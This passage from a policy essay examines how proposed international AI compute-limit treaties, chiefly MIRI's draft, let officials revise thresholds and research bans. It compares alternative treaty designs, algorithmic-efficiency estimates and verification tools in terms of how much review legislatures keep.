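| 6. Superintelligence | Build it under continuing safeguards | None under the agreement |

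The last column is an inference from American practice, since the appendix does not discuss domestic approval.

Nearly all the binding limits arrive in the fourth of the six stages, so the first three mainly prepare a package. This is fairly good for reviewers, because Congress would see the whole text before American companies had given up any training, and could refuse it with little loss. The main irreversible loss would be secrecy, since a government that has disclosed where its data centres are cannot make them secret again.

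Scher and colleagues also consider dividing the fourth stage. Countries could declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty days, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build up their capacity, but it would also give anyone who wanted to hide chips more time to do so.

The charge that steps escape review is much stronger for the last two stages. Article I prohibits superintelligence, so governments would have to amend it before anyone could lawfully build one, and a two-member council could adopt that amendment. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, such as years of success in solving alignment problems and expert consensus, but leave the details open.

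If MIRI is right about the danger, the decision to permit building superintelligence would be the riskiest in the series, and it could also have the fewest reviewers. This follows from Articles I and XIV, though Scher and colleagues don't draw the conclusion.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls to a third each year. The limit of 10^24 operations would therefore have to fall to 10^24 ÷ 3^t after t years to hold capability constant, reaching a hundredth of its original level after about 4.2 years.

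The ban would then begin at 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts monitoring. Sixteen H100s can do that much training in a week. To make a forbidden run take two years again, governments would have to cut the permitted cluster to about a sixth of one H100, which is less computing power than some gaming cards have.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' measured capabilities with their training compute and estimates a sixfold improvement each year. For the most efficient models, its central estimate is about ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model, and it relies partly on subjective weights.

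| Yearly improvement | Time until the limit must fall a hundredfold | Limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 times (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 9 times (same source, most efficient models) | 2.1 years | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10^20 |

These figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

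*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes in method could account for most of the improvement in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023, and that their benefits grew with the scale of training. If a treaty stopped training runs from growing, efficiency might improve more slowly than it has in the past, and governments would then have less reason to lower the threshold.

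If the improvement continued, compute limits would eventually fail. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that they would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Upkeep or a new restriction

Suppose the director-general lowers the limit after a year from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A company in Lyon had planned to train a translation model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors could have approved that training run the year before, but it is now prohibited. The technical body can reply that the change only maintains the original restriction, because developers can still build models as capable as the best that the old limit allowed when governments signed.

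An unchanged compute limit could become stricter relative to what companies want to use, yet looser in the models it permits. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has been growing fivefold each year. If that growth would have continued without a treaty, the ratio between the compute companies wanted to use and the limit would be 25 times larger after two years. But if efficiency improved threefold each year, the limit would by then permit models that would have taken nine times as much compute at the start.

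A legislature therefore needs to know whether it is approving a limit on the number of operations or on the level of capability. The preamble and first article of MIRI's draft are about preventing superintelligence, which suggests a limit on capability. But a company deciding whether to build a data centre will probably look at the number of operations.

Even if everyone accepted capability as the measure, the technical body would have great freedom in setting the limit. After one year, it could cite the threefold estimate and set the limit at 3.3 × 10^23, or cite the sixtyfold estimate and set it at 1.7 × 10^22. It could call either change upkeep, though the second limit is one-twentieth of the first.

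Tests could narrow this range. Article XIII lets the technical body test newly trained models to see whether the thresholds need to change. If a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP performed as well as one that had needed 10^24 when governments signed, that would be good evidence for halving the limit. However, the technical body chooses the tests. It may give governments a summary, but the director-general decides whether the danger is serious enough to release detailed results, so legislators might never see the evidence for a change.

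### What the research ban changes

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but think it is necessary, since AI could otherwise keep improving through better methods. They also fear sudden jumps like the transformer, the design behind modern language models. By one estimate they cite, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

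If the ban worked perfectly, efficiency would stay where it was when the agreement began. The technical body could then defend a lower threshold as upkeep only if it had evidence that forbidden research was continuing.

The research ban would make the compute threshold more stable, but much of the discretion would shift to defining which research is banned. A division of the technical body could change which work is permitted, monitored or banned, and the director-general could make such changes immediately for thirty days. A legislature can add up successive cuts to a threshold, but it has no similar way to measure the cumulative effect of changes to a definition.

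Those changes would also affect individuals, because each country would have to punish banned research. A scientist in Toronto might start a paper on cheaper AI training while the subject was legal, then be unable to publish it because the subject had been banned before the paper was finished.

American courts might provide some review. Scher and colleagues note that it is still disputed whether the government can restrict nuclear weapons information that private citizens produce themselves. In 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could decide.

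### A cap with yearly reviews

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler treaty in 2023. It would regulate models above 10^21 FLOP and prohibit developing, possessing or using any above 10^24 FLOP. Because it prohibits use, it would also apply to many existing models that MIRI's draft would leave running.

This treaty would take effect after only two states had ratified it. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the main threshold, but the text contains no voting rule for changing it. Until the parties agreed on a rule, an objecting state could argue that, under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a change needed its acceptance.

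Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would also oblige the parties to negotiate an international agency, which would adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. A legislature ratifying the treaty would therefore approve the agency's role before anyone had designed the agency. The legislature would get a second vote if the agreement creating the agency also needed ratification.

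### A treaty that waits for a trigger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty in which governments agree in advance to stop AI development if it becomes dangerous. Developers would have to undergo audits above a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise this threshold. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its developer paused development.

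This could attract legislators who disagree about the danger. Someone who expects a catastrophe can vote for the treaty because it requires a pause, while someone who doesn't can vote for it because the pause may never happen. Both know what the treaty would require, but they rely on opposite predictions about the institutes.

The weak point of the duty to pause is its trigger. Scholefield and colleagues do not define an unacceptable risk or give the institutes a voting rule, so it is unclear whether one country's institute could force a pause in another country. They also acknowledge that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. A parliament could therefore approve the duty without being able to tell what evidence would trigger it.

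### Limits that end unless governments agree

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a compute limit should end. None of the eight sets of agreements Finke examines lists specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a country can leave before the treaty has met its goal.

Finke's solution reverses the order of the ozone treaties. The AI limit would apply from the start, and governments would settle the conditions for relaxing it later. A new organisation would propose those conditions during the agreement's five-year term. The conditions would have to address AI outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

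A government could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, because members might need to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. If no such country could catch up, Finke would drop the exit clause.

An expiry date gives governments a chance to refuse to extend a treaty, but it does not guarantee their legislatures a vote. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended the New START nuclear treaty by five years. Russia's parliament voted on the extension, but the US Senate did not, because the treaty it had approved in 2010 already allowed an extension.

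Finke also accepts that AI would keep improving under the limit. If training became three times as efficient each year, after five years the same number of operations would achieve what once took 243 times as many. In effect, the limit would have loosened considerably before anyone applied the conditions for relaxing it. Finke warns that companies could spend the limit's final years preparing to expand and lobbying against renewal.

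### The four tests

None of these proposals rates itself on the four complaints about review, so the entries below are judgements based on their terms.

| Design | No review | Weaker review | Unreviewed total | Late review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, for emergency changes lasting up to 30 days | Yes; two governments can amend the agreement for every party | Serious; the threshold has no floor and definitions can widen | Serious; leaving means losing the hardware |
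| Miotti and Wasil | Unclear; the text has no voting rule for changes | Likely once an agency adjusts the limits | Moderate; yearly reviews but no floor | Moderate; six months' notice and no surrender of chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Possible when institutes revise the threshold | Yes; experts decide when the duty to pause applies | Moderate; the duty is visible but its trigger is vague | Possible; a pause may follow years of investment |
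| Finke | Little; the parties must agree on new conditions | Depends on each country's rules for extensions | Low for tightening, but the limit loosens as methods improve | Low; the term ends after five years |

Supporters of MIRI's draft could object to the draft's rating on the unreviewed total because a threshold cannot fall below zero. A legislature that ratified the agreement would therefore know that the worst case was a complete ban on AI training. This argument resembles the defence of adjustments under the Montreal Protocol, which could at most end the use of chemicals already listed.

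The comparison works well for the threshold but much less well for the rest of the agreement. As the largest permitted cluster shrinks, inspectors might have to monitor ordinary computers, and the research ban could spread to other approaches to AI. A legislator who accepts a ban on giant training runs has not necessarily agreed to either extension.

### Fast revision and later approval

The case for fast revision is strongest after a sudden discovery. If a new method reduced the necessary compute sevenfold overnight, a treaty that took years to amend would permit models far more capable than its drafters intended. Even without one, if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall more than two-thousandfold in seven years, about the time the Kyoto Protocol took to gather enough ratifications.

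Letting technical officials respond within a day solves that problem by removing the vote that would otherwise come first. The size of the conflict between a fast response and a prior vote depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Suppose a legislature needs six months to vote, which is also the notice period for adjustments under the Montreal Protocol. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it will fall by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. Governments could allow for this by setting the initial limit at a little over half the level they consider dangerous. If it falls sixtyfold each year, they would need to start at about an eighth of that level. This margin would preserve the legislature's vote but prohibit some harmless models.

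At the highest rate, the limit in the table would be so low after two years that 16 H100s could reach it in about five hours. A parliament might be too slow to maintain such a limit, but inspectors would also have trouble enforcing it, and that may be the bigger problem. The estimates that most strongly support bypassing legislatures therefore also suggest that compute limits would not work for long.

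This favours different procedures for sudden jumps and steady improvement. Officials need emergency power to respond to a jump, but they can usually ask for a vote on a trend that they can measure and announce months ahead. This division of power is a judgement, and it would fail if nearly all progress came in unpredictable jumps.

### Safeguards that would fit

A legislature could approve a range instead of a single number. For example, officials could lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP on their own but would need a new vote to go further. This authority would last about two years with threefold yearly improvements, or about one year with ninefold improvements. The legislature would therefore vote again before the total change became very large.

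Emergency cuts should probably last longer than the thirty days in MIRI's draft, provided they then expire. Thirty days is too short for most legislatures to act, and the council can then make the cut permanent. A cut that expired after six months unless legislatures approved it would restrict companies for longer at first but leave the final decision with elected members.

Raising the limit needs a stricter rule than lowering it, because a company can restart a training run that officials wrongly stopped, but nobody may be able to recall a dangerous superintelligence. Governments could let cuts to the limit take effect before a vote but require legislatures to approve any increase above the original limit, and especially any decision to lift the ban itself. People who think the danger is exaggerated will object that delay can also do permanent harm, such as when patients die waiting for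 a treatment that more capable AI would have found. That objection supports setting a deadline for the vote more than it supports leaving the decision to two governments.

Legislatures could approve a list of specific forbidden research techniques and make urgent additions temporary. A list would be easier to evade than a broad definition, but scientists would know what was illegal.

The usual right to refuse a later step and keep the earlier commitment works badly for compute limits. If one country could stay at 10^24 while the others moved to 10^23, developers would have a strong reason to train there. A collective right, such as letting a third of the parties block a permanent change, would be a better protection for smaller countries.

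### Verification as a first step

Many people who disagree about limits could agree to build the means of checking them first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that inspectors have to locate AI chips before they can show that nobody is using them for a forbidden run. Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Interviews and whistleblower protections would help enforce almost any later agreement.

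This would make some later steps cheaper, as when the inspectors in the earlier example move from chemical plants to drug laboratories. Once inspectors monitor a site with 50,000 chips, checking for runs above 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24 probably costs little more.

Verification would help most with the first few cuts to the compute limit and much less with later ones, because inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Developers could also spread one training run across many small sites.

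Slow cables between chips might also help little if governments wanted to control how people use AI, as well as how companies train it. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training without stopping ordinary use. Governments would learn almost nothing from them about what the model was doing. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models did not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved considerably since then, and checking their work would require much more intrusive monitoring.

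Better hardware could reduce the need for visits, but it may arrive late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) assesses twenty mechanisms and finds that those most useful for checking treaties are the least developed. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for widespread use. Even on the shortest schedule, with threefold yearly improvements, a compute limit would have to fall more than 400-fold over five and a half years to hold capability constant. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one type of secure processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

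Scher and Thiergart note that many verification methods would also help to enforce domestic rules. A legislature that approved verification first would therefore not waste the money if no international limit followed. This makes verification a safer first step than one whose value depends entirely on the next step.

But some verification tools can also enforce rules. A camera can show inspectors what is happening in a data centre, while a remote off-switch would let the council shut it down. Article VII of MIRI's draft allows both, and lets the technical body update its verification methods unless the council vetoes the change. A country could therefore agree to cameras and later have to install off-switches without another vote at home. Those switches could enforce almost any limit the council adopted afterwards, so legislatures have good reason to require separate approval for them.
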